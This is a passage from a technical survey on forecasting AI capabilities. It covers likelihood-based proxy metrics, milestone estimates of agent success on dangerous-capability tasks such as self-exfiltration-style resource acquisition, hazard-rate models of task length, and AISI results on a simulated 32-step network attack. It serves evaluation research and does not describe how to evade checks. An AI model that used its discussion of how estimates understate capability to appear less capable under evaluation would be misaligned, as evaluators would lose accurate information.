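Du and colleagues tested whether continuous metrics remove the change in slope they had found at a training loss of about 2.2. They rescored their snapshots on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. On both tests, the slope of correct-answer probability changed at about the same loss as that of accuracy. The Brier score was already falling before that point, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for assigning equal probability to all four options.

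They argue that lowering the Brier score without getting it below 0.75 shouldn't count as progress on the task. A model that always gives option A 100% probability averages 1.5 on a test whose correct answers are evenly distributed over four letters. A model that always gives each letter 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, yet neither model has learned anything that connects questions to answers. The drop from 1.14 to 0.90 in the table above could be an improvement of this kind, if it reflected only a general loss of confidence.

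The same reasoning makes the LaMDA result less persuasive. Du and colleagues suspect, from the size of the published scores, that the 2023 paper divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks it plotted, and only the largest model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would then mostly show models becoming less confident in wrong answers. This argument depends on Du and colleagues' guess about the scaling.

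They make a similar objection to earlier work that found smooth progress on BIG-Bench by measuring the perplexity of the correct option, which falls as that option's log-likelihood rises. In that work the wrong options also became more probable, and the probabilities of correct and wrong options separated only near the end of training. One measure can therefore show progress before the upturn when another shows none. Log-likelihood also rises as the model becomes more familiar with the subject and the wording of answers, whereas the correct option's share of the probability across all options measures only how well the model tells right from wrong.

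The formula for the share gives some further support to Du and colleagues. Let g be the gap in log-probability between the correct option and each of three equally likely wrong ones. The share is then

q\* = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−g))

which is close to 0.25 + 0.19g when g is small. A gap of only 0.1 lifts the share by 1.9 percentage points. Long answers under all-or-nothing scoring can hide a good deal of improvement near zero, but this formula has no flat stretch near 25% in which a steadily growing gap could hide. If the average share stays at 25%, either the typical gap is close to zero or gains on some questions are cancelling losses on others.

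Noise can hide small gains in the flat part of the accuracy curve. Random guessing has a standard error of 0.37 percentage points on MMLU's 14,042 test questions and 1.2 points on the 1,346 C-Eval questions used in this experiment. A real gain of half a point on MMLU or two points on C-Eval could therefore be indistinguishable from guessing.

### Whether a turn against loss is a threshold

Du and colleagues write the score above guessing as a function f(L) of the training loss L when L is below a critical value η, and as zero otherwise. This definition doesn't require the score to jump at η. Scores climb gradually as the loss falls below η, so η is a breakpoint in the curve but poor evidence that the underlying ability changed abruptly.

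Plotting against loss doesn't create the turn. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls smoothly as models grow, so Du and colleagues can convert η into a critical model size by inverting the power law. As with linear and logarithmic axes, a sharp corner would still appear after the change of axis, but an ordinary bend could move, because equal drops in loss require larger and larger increases in scale. With the Chinchilla constants and unlimited text, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 requires a model 1.7 times as large, while lowering it from 2.0 to 1.9 requires one 3.1 times as large. Du and colleagues identified the turn from their plots and didn't report a statistical comparison between a corner and a smooth bend.

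The turn seems to depend on how difficult the task is. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues think RACE is easier because each question comes with a passage containing the answer, while MMLU and C-Eval require knowledge from school, university and professional courses. They also suggest a link to grokking, in which a small network's performance on new examples goes from chance to near perfect long after it has memorised its training data. A language model might similarly master one pattern in its training text while still fitting the whole text poorly.

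Their results are strong evidence that discrete scoring did not produce the turn on these two examinations. They reveal less about its cause.

### Likelihood-based proxies since 2025

Recent work has mostly used continuous metrics to decide which of several models or training sets is better. This is easier than predicting the scale at which accuracy will rise, since a metric only has to rank the candidates correctly. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 bodies of text, with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random starting points for each. It checked how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two training texts would produce the better billion-parameter model. Ranking by the benchmark accuracy of 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of these comparisons right.

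With continuous metrics, small models trained with 0.01% of the large model's compute gave more than 80% correct decisions on MMLU, ARC, the commonsense test HellaSwag and two sets of programming problems. The programming results are the most relevant to hidden progress. Small models solved too few of these problems for their accuracy to be useful in comparing training texts, but the probabilities they gave to correct solutions predicted which of two large models would be more accurate in about 80% of pairs. On two mathematics benchmarks, the same change of metric didn't help predict the large models' accuracy. Decisions there became predictable only when Magnusson and colleagues scored the large models by probability too.

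The best metrics for small models were the raw probability of the correct answer and, more surprisingly, the total probability of all the answer options. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much a model has read about the subject. Closer to the target size, accuracy and the metrics that penalise probability on wrong options tended to overtake both. This fits the 2024 analysis well, because familiarity with a subject distinguishes the training texts early on, while the ability to tell the options apart matters more later.

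These models also give a reason to be cautious about the turn on MMLU. Magnusson and colleagues report better than trivial MMLU performance from models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens. Du and colleagues found that models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed near chance. The question format may explain much of the difference, because *DataDecide* scores each option as a continuation of the question, which suits small models. Training data also differed, and the smooth curve on RACE suggests that the examination format alone doesn't cause a turn. Still, an evaluator who finds a flat stretch on a multiple-choice test should try another question format before concluding that the models lack the ability.

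Magnusson and colleagues also tried to forecast accuracy in two steps, first predicting the loss on the task from compute and then predicting accuracy from that loss with an S-shaped curve. When they fitted the curves to all the smaller models, the standard version missed the billion-parameter models' accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. For the same compute, none of the eight versions they tried did better than ranking small models of one size. The largest model in the fit was more than half the size of the target, so the small error is weak evidence of how well the method would forecast targets ten or a hundred times larger than the fitted models.

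Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended the approach to problems with long solutions. They feed a model a solution written by an expert (in practice, usually another language model) and record the probabilities it gives to each next token. The model doesn't have to solve anything itself. A plain average over a long solution may bury the few tokens that decide it, which is why some researchers track the largest loss on any token. Patel and colleagues use weighted averages instead:

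Φ = Σ_t w_t m_t / Σ_t w_t

The term m_t measures agreement with the expert at token t, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. The weight w_t can favour, for example, rare tokens or tokens where the model is uncertain. Ten measures and eight kinds of weight give 80 metrics.

They used these metrics to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose the metrics using four benchmarks and tested the ranking on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair of test benchmarks. A learned combination of all 80 metrics reached a mean rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for loss on general web text. No metric was best on every benchmark, so an evaluator needs some benchmark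 results before knowing which ones to trust.

Another experiment used an early part of one 7-billion-parameter model's training run to predict the model's accuracy about 18 times further into the run. Across ten benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points with the paper's metric, compared with 5.9 with web-text loss and 5.5 with compute. The paper's metric gave the most accurate predictions on five of the ten benchmarks but did much worse than the alternatives on some of the others. On ARC Easy, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss.

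These metrics are less useful for deciding whether an ability grew smoothly. Patel and colleagues show that some of them follow power laws through training, but they chose those metrics from a set of 80 because the curves extrapolated well. The forecasts are credible because they checked this choice on later snapshots that they had held out. However, a metric selected for its smoothness can't be evidence that the underlying ability has no threshold.

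### Reasoning models and agents

All of these metrics require the probabilities of the model under test. Evaluators can calculate these probabilities for any open model, but companies that sell access to a closed model often return only its text, or probabilities for just a few candidate tokens. Patel and colleagues need only the text of the expert's solutions, so a closed model can write them. But they need probabilities from the model whose ability they forecast, so that model can't be closed unless its developer supplies them.

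The log-likelihood of a reference answer can also mislead on open-ended tasks, where the reference is only one of many valid answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 80% of the time and spreads its successes evenly over 1,000 different correct programs, including the reference. The reference program then has a probability of 0.08% and a log-likelihood of −7.1. A weaker model that succeeds 5% of the time, always with the reference program, has a log-likelihood of −3.0, so the metric ranks the weaker model higher. The success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all valid answers, but nobody can list them all for most programming problems, let alone for essays or research projects. The *DataDecide* results on programming show that a reference solution can still be useful for comparing similar models.

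Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The probability of the final answer a to a question x is therefore a sum over every chain r that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

A model can write far too many chains of reasoning for evaluators to add up the probabilities of them all, so they have to sample. Once a chain is written, the answer is often almost settled. Suppose 30% of a model's chains lead it to give the right answer a probability of 99%, and the other 70% lead it to give that answer 1%. The average is 30.4%, close to the 30% an evaluator would get by counting correct answers, so the continuous metric loses most of its advantage over repeated sampling. Evaluators can get an exact probability by asking for the answer without any reasoning, but this measures success at a different task.

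Scoring the probabilities a model assigns to an expert's solution avoids sampling, but it tests recognition more than problem-solving. The model sees only correct steps, including any insight it would have missed, and never has to recover from its own mistakes. Patel and colleagues score only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, by which point the expert may have done the hardest part. They found that recognition correlates with success across the models they tested, which is useful for ranking models but doesn't show how well a model must recognize solutions before it begins to succeed.

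The gap is probably wider for agents, which act over many steps by running programs, browsing or using other tools. An agent's early actions determine what it sees later, so a record of an expert's work may contain files and error messages that the agent would never have produced. Patel and colleagues did not test their metrics on agents or open-ended writing.

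## Estimating whole-task success from separate steps

An agent that completes a ten-part task once in ten thousand attempts could be completing each part 40% of the time. Evaluators who can't read a model's probabilities can still count how often it completes each part. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate of whole-task success that would otherwise take a huge number of complete runs. The estimate's accuracy depends on how the parts affect one another.

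### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the procedure in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to bound the chance that an agent could do things such as acquire resources or set up its own infrastructure, where complete successes are rare. They divided each task into milestones, which are checkpoints that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. If complete runs produce no success, the evaluator starts the agent at each milestone in turn, as if it had already done everything before it, and records how often it reaches the next one. The estimate for a task with m steps is

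P(task) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

where p_i is the step success rate at step i. This is exact as long as the agent starts each step from the kind of state it would have reached by itself.

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent completes each 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task 0.25% of the time. In 100 complete runs there is a 78% chance of seeing no success at all, and a single success would put the estimate at 1%, four times too high. Only about five of the runs reach the second step, so the evaluator learns very little about it. For roughly the same cost, the evaluator could run each half of the task 100 times. If each estimated rate has variance v = p(1 − p)/n, the product of the two has variance

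2p²v + v²

which is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ here, compared with 24.9 × 10⁻⁶ for complete runs. Højmark and colleagues, who tested the method in 2024, simulated both designs ten million times and found the variance about 9.5 times lower with milestones. By the same formula, splitting the task into four equally hard steps, at 22% each, would make it 27 times lower. The saving is smaller if the evaluator can stop a complete run as soon as it fails the first milestone. The same budget then pays for about 190 complete runs, and the advantage falls to a factor of five.

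Phuong and colleagues ran the agent only ten times from each milestone, so they needed a way to handle steps with no successes. They gave each step a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and updated it on the ten runs. They then reported an upper bound that the whole-task success rate has a 97.5% probability of falling below. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) re-examine the result for "Implement paper", a four-milestone task on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty runs. The published bound was below 1 in 2,700. Ten complete runs without a success would give a bound of 28% under a uniform prior on the whole-task rate, and would take about the same effort as the forty runs if the steps are equally long.

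Much of that difference comes from assumptions. A uniform prior puts the average success rate at 50% per step, which makes the average for the whole task 1 in 16 with four steps and 1 in 1,024 with ten, before anyone has run the agent. An evaluator can therefore lower the estimate by dividing the task into more steps. As with the tokens of an answer, multiplying also assumes that the steps don't tend to succeed or fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which one hidden condition decides every step of a run. If a task has two steps and the condition holds in 5% of runs, each step succeeds 5% of the time when tested from a fresh start. The product is 0.25%, but the agent completes the whole task 5% of the time.

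The bound also applies only to a single attempt, while an agent in use may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make with its chance of completing the task still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed. Their calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed from states it reaches itself than from prepared ones, which the milestone runs don't test.

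### Milestone estimates compared with complete runs

Højmark and colleagues built ten small tasks with two to eight milestones each. In one, the agent had to write a script and then use the script's output in two more scripts. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the rest. The researchers started each later step from the result of a randomly chosen successful run of the previous step by the same agent. They ran every step and every complete task 100 times.

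At first they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted each intermediate answer correctly and in order. The milestone method's 97.5% interval then contained the measured rate on nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final output, the measured rate lay outside the interval on these seven:

| Task | Success with every milestone in order | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Success on final output only |
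|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Time to run to the Moon | 20% | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| Three linked scripts | 72% | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Gift-exchange puzzle | 38% | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| File scavenger hunt | 46% | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Sales figures | 73% | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Freon volumes | 58% | 56% | 65% | 91% |

The misses on the Moon task and the linked scripts are within the sampling error of 100 runs, but those on the last three tasks are far too large for that. The estimate was too low on all seven tasks, as expected, because the product estimates success along only one route. A run that passes every milestone in order nearly always ends with the right output, but a run with the right output may have skipped a milestone, reordered the work or corrected an earlier mistake. Low estimates are a problem for someone trying to establish that a dangerous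 task is out of reach, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

The size of the error should depend on how many routes a task allows. Højmark and colleagues think the method suits a task such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where it is hard to imagine a different order of steps. But a set of bugs can be fixed in any order, and a website can be built with many tools. Phuong and colleagues had trouble defining milestones for one of their tasks, which involved a computer worm.

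Under strict grading, the estimate missed on only one task, which required modifying a program twice. The miss was caused by the starting point used for the second step. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Starting the second step from those solutions gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task. When Højmark and colleagues started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The better starting code must therefore have raised the second step's success rate from roughly 1% to roughly 60%. The measured rate for the whole task was 1%, which lies between the two estimates, but this was a single success in 100 runs, too few to tell which estimate was closer. In early trials, starting from human-written solutions lowered some estimates and raised others, and the drops may have occurred because the agent was working with code it would never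 have written.

### Expert help measured in bits

When the agent couldn't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each turn the agent produces several possible next actions, and software removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the probability the model gave them. An expert picks the first action on the list that would make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent received, measured in bits. Each bit halves the estimated success rate, so a run that needed b bits gets an estimate of 2^(−b).

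The method can underestimate success because it counts one bit even for the first action on the list, however obvious that action was. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task in which the agent submits the number 1, then doubles it and submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. GPT-3.5 completed the task 96% of the time, but the method counted one bit for each of the eight turns and so estimated a success rate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

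A different conversion from bits to probability wouldn't help, because two tasks can need the same number of bits and have very different success rates. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, until it needs as many bits as a hard one, and its success rate would still be much higher.

As an alternative, Højmark and colleagues had the expert estimate the success rate for each turn by counting how many of the sampled actions would make progress. Multiplying these rates gave estimates much closer to the measured success rates: 98% for the doubling task and 37% for the scavenger hunt (measured at 46%), but only 24% for the freon task (measured at 58%). The expert continues from the best sample after each turn, so this method has the same problem with starting states as the human-written solutions.

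### From step success to task length

If every step has the same success rate p and any error is fatal, the agent completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the length that the agent completes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, a step success rate of 90% gives a length of 6.6 steps. At 99% the length is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. When the error rate is small, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the length by about ten. On a test of single steps, the change from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

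The formula fits easily with the smooth power-law account. If the loss per step is cN^(−α), then −ln p is the same quantity, and the length completed half the time is

H = 0.69 N^α / c

This relationship is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With α = 0.5, a model has to be four times as large to double the length of task it can complete, and with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 it has to be nearly eight times as large.

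Models with similar step success rates can differ greatly in the length of task they can complete. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also gave models their running-total task in a single message, and measured the longest list of words whose numbers each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and any error made the final total wrong, these lengths would correspond to step success rates of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. The largest models that answered without reasoning first, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not get past six words, while R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, passed 100. Reasoning before answering can therefore increase task length by a factor that might otherwise take several generations of larger models to reach, and a capability curve plotted against parameter count would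 show that increase as a jump.

Most real tasks don't come with a natural count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in the time a person would need instead. He used data from METR, a research organisation that times people on software and research tasks and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work given that it hasn't failed yet. Success then halves with every additional stretch of T₅₀ minutes:

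S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. It doesn't matter whether the evaluator treats an hour's work as one step or sixty, which removes some of the arbitrariness of milestones.

In this model, the half-life, T₅₀, determines the task length for every other success rate. The length is 32% of T₅₀ for 80% success, about a seventh for 90%, and about a seventieth for 99%. METR had estimated 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is 25%, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 32% given the noise. He also drew the exponential curve over METR's data for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve with one fewer parameter. He presented the constant failure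 rate as a default that better evidence could overturn.

### Falling hazard or mixed difficulty

The evidence came within a year. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

where λ sets the overall length scale and k the shape. With k = 1 the hazard is constant. With k below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered near 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37.

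The change matters most far away from the half-life. These are the predictions for an agent with a half-life of one hour:

| Task length | Success with k = 1 | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The task length that agents complete 99% of the time drops from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task can be for agents to complete it with 99% reliability.

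Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, so a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce k = 0.6 even if the hazard is constant within each task. The value therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because they have understood it by then. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If the agent had the same constant hazard on every task, the one-hour result would predict only 4% success at four hours. The curve flattens because nearly all the successes at four hours come from the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

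Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A suitable mix of task difficulties can produce the same Weibull curve for the whole suite from any within-task k equal to or higher than the fitted value. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a within-task hazard that falls, stays constant or rises.

Running the agent twice on the same task gives more information. In the mixed example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, the same as the success rate for one run of a two-hour task. This holds for any mix of constant hazards, since surviving one hour twice is as likely as surviving two hours once. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first, so two short runs both succeed more often than one run of double length. If the hazard falls, both succeed less often. In general, the curve for two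 successes is the curve for one success shifted by a factor of 2^(1/k) in length.

Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of run records, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. In the older set, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to rule out causes that runs started together might share. In the newer set, the intervals for three of five models did. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, rather than estimated how long they would need, none of the ten leading models in the newer set had a clear result.

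These results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the records. Zhao assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder per minute for an agent, the calculation gives k above 1 even if the hazard stays constant within a run. Hidden conditions common to both runs would have the same effect. So the finding weakens the claim of a falling hazard more than it supports a rising one. Zhao says evaluators would need to run the same task at several lengths to tell whether the hazard rises or longer tasks are just harder.

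### What happens inside a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the length of the same kind of task. Nine models worked on four artificial tasks with 2 to 32 steps, including updating several account balances and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Most of the models were old by 2026 standards, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, p^H fitted the results better than a straight line or a cliff did. The other eight looked like cliffs, with near-perfect success up to some length and then a collapse.

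The chain task shows how far off a constant step success rate can be. Under p^H, doubling the length should square the success rate. Three models were still above 50% at eight links:

| Model | Success at 8 links | Predicted at 16 | Measured at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |

All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs and no single figure is precise. But all three fell short of the prediction, two of them by a wide margin. An evaluator who had measured these models only on short chains would have badly overestimated their success on long ones.

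Mittal also reports that accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it seems, because each result builds on the last and one mistake makes later results wrong as well. Average accuracy would therefore fall over a run even if the step success rate, which counts only runs that are correct so far, stayed constant. Agents rarely recovered after a first error, but a wrong account balance produces no error message. Software agents can run a test and see it fail, so these tasks probably understate how often agents recover in practice.

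Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by scoring each step on whether the model updated its running total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. When they removed every mistake from the record of earlier turns, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. These models got worse only when the record contained errors. A run with no mistakes so far has an error-free record, so for these models a constant p should predict all-or-nothing success quite well, at least on this task and up to 100 turns.

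In one experiment, removing earlier turns from the model's view reduced the effect of past mistakes. But Mittal found that shortening the visible history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. These results needn't conflict, because the removed text can contain mistakes that lead to more mistakes or notes the model needs to continue.

Longer tasks can also fail in ways that short ones hardly test. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robot-manipulation tasks. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it, however many the agent actually took, and lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. As tasks grew, planning errors and forgotten instructions made up a larger share of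 the failures. A language model assigned the causes, and they checked its labels against human ones on only 40 runs, so the exact proportions are uncertain. If the shift is real, a step success rate measured on short tasks leaves out part of what goes wrong in long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability as tasks get longer.

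### Effects on the curve against scale

Each of these departures also changes how success on a fixed task rises with model size, and a threshold might seem to appear in that curve. Recovery is the simplest to calculate. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). At p = 99%, repairing half the errors raises the task length completed half the time from 69 steps to about 138, and repairing nine in ten raises it to about 693. If r is the same for every model size, the curve moves to the left and keeps its shape. If larger models are also better at repair, the curve becomes steeper. For example, if the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired both fall as N^(−0.5), the effective exponent is 1, and going from 10% to 90% success takes a 22-fold increase in size, compared with about 480-fold for an exponent of 0.5.

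When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one can largely determine how success on the whole task changes. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by FAR.AI, models success on a long task by adding up −ln p over its steps, where p is the chance of completing a step, just as the loss on an answer adds up over its tokens. With nine steps at 99% and one bottleneck step at 50%, the agent completes the task 46% of the time, and perfecting the other nine would raise that only to 50%. The task's success curve therefore mostly follows the bottleneck step, and has a threshold if that step has one.

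A changing hazard affects steepness directly. Suppose that larger models stretch the Weibull length scale, so that λ grows as N^γ. For a task of length t, the transformed success rate is

F = log(−log S) = k log t − kγ log N + constant

F is still a straight line on a log scale, but its slope is −kγ instead of −γ. Raising success on the task from 10% to 90% requires λ to grow 22-fold if k = 1, about 170-fold if k = 0.6, and only 4.7-fold if k = 2. A hazard that rises within the task (k > 1) can therefore make a steady gain in the length of tasks a system can complete look like a sudden gain in ability. If success on one long task goes from 10% to 90% while the half-life grows only fivefold, that is not yet evidence of a threshold, because k = 2 would produce the same rise.

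## Partial credit from checkpoints and rubrics

The milestone method starts an agent partway through a task, but an evaluator can also start the agent at the beginning and give partial credit for the parts it completes. Many benchmarks published in 2026 do this because their tasks are so long that even leading agents seldom finish them. Some use checkpoints, and others use a rubric, which is a list of requirements the finished work has to meet. The rule for combining these checks into one score affects how sudden a gain looks, and some rules can almost completely hide a real threshold.

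### Rules for combining the checks

The simplest rule is the fraction of checkpoints passed, in any order. A weighted sum lets some checkpoints count for more than others:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here r_k is the score on checkpoint k, from 0 to 1, and w_k is its weight. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for 46 command-line tasks, which include reproducing experiments and repairing scientific software. It weights all checkpoints equally by default and adds weight to the final goal when a task needs it. A checkpoint can also earn partial credit. For example, a reproduced measurement scores 1 if it falls within a tolerance of the reference value, and less as the error grows.

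If the steps have a fixed order, the evaluator can record the fraction of steps completed before the first failure.

Some rubrics also have critical items, and failing any one of them sets the whole score to zero. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) applies this rule to 50 tasks in two simulated banks. An agent that makes a payment before the approval comes through scores zero, however good the rest of its work is.

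Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, found that zeroing the score often gave agents nothing for meaningful progress. They use a softer formula:

s = max[0, c − 0.3(1 − n)]

where c is the average score on the critical items and n the average on the others. An agent that passes three of four critical items and half of the others scores 60%, compared with 0 under the strict rule.

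The differences are easiest to see on one hypothetical task with ten steps. Suppose the agent has the same success rate p at every step and the steps don't affect one another. The expected fraction passed is then p. The expected furthest-step score is

(p + p² + … + p¹⁰) / 10

and full success is p¹⁰. For the critical-item rule, suppose that two of the ten steps are critical.

| Step success rate | Fraction passed | Zero if either critical step fails | Furthest step reached | Full success |
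|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 54% | 36% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 76% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Every step here has the same success rate, so a weighted sum gives the same result as the fraction passed, whatever the weights. Weights matter only when steps differ in difficulty. The softer PPT-Eval formula gives 74% in the top row, much closer to the fraction passed than to the strict rule's score.

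An agent that succeeds at 80% of steps could therefore have a published score anywhere from 11% to 80%. Under the smooth power-law account, full success follows the same curve as the fraction passed, but shifted to larger models, by a factor of 100 if the exponent is 0.5. The furthest-step score averages the success curves for tasks of one to ten steps, so it rises over a wider range of model sizes. With the same exponent, going from 10% to 90% takes roughly a 1,300-fold increase in model size, compared with about 480-fold for full success.

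### How an average can hide a threshold

Suppose now that nine of the ten steps succeed 95% of the time, and the tenth is a bottleneck that an older model never completes. A newer model completes it 95% of the time. The rate of full success rises from 0 to 60%, while the fraction of steps passed rises from 85.5% to 95%. The ability needed for the tenth step appeared abruptly, but a plot of the fraction passed would show only a modest improvement. In a task with 27 checkpoints, the same change would raise the fraction passed by only 3.5 percentage points.

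The fraction passed also can't distinguish a gain on one step from general improvement. If all ten steps had improved together from 85.5% to 95%, the score would have risen by the same amount, and full success would have gone from 21% to 60%. The older model could then already have done the whole task about one time in five, which would matter to anyone worried about models being able to do it.

How much the furthest-step score rises depends on where the bottleneck is. The score goes from 0 to 76% if the bottleneck is the first step, from 35% to 76% if it is the fifth, and from 70% to 76% if it is the last. An evaluator could make the fraction passed more sensitive by giving the bottleneck half the total weight, which would make the score double from 47.5% to 95%. But that requires knowing which step is the bottleneck before any model has passed it.

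Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing a capability curve for each step alongside the combined score. In the example, nine of the curves would be flat and the tenth would jump. When steps have a fixed order, each step's success rate should count only the runs that reached that step, and the evaluator should report the number of those runs. If no run reaches a step, the evaluator needs the milestone method.

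A jump in the success rate on one step doesn't prove a sudden gain in capability, because each checkpoint is itself scored all-or-nothing. A checkpoint such as "recovers the password" may involve five actions that all have to succeed. The evaluator can divide such a step further, or run it often enough to measure low success rates in the weaker models.

### Steps reached on a 32-step range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attack has 32 sequential steps, and AISI publishes both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete runs. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 runs, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6,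 the next best, averaged 16. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the share of runs completed rose from 0 to 30%, while the average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%.

Comparing the average number of steps completed with the number of complete runs gives a rough test of whether the steps are equally hard. If Opus 4.6 had the same success rate at every step, its average of 16 steps would imply a rate of about 95%. It would then finish the range 22% of the time and have about a 9% chance of no complete runs in ten. For Mythos Preview, an average of 22 steps implies a rate of 97.6% and four or five complete runs in ten, but AISI observed three. Both models finished less often than expected from their averages, which suggests that some later steps are harder than the early ones, though with ten runs each, chance could also explain the difference.

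AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that it's impossible to tell from the step counts whether a particular step was beyond the model's skill or the model had lost the ability to plan over such a long task. Starting some runs just after the point where it stalled would help to separate these explanations. If the model then advanced at its earlier pace, one hard step would be the more likely cause.

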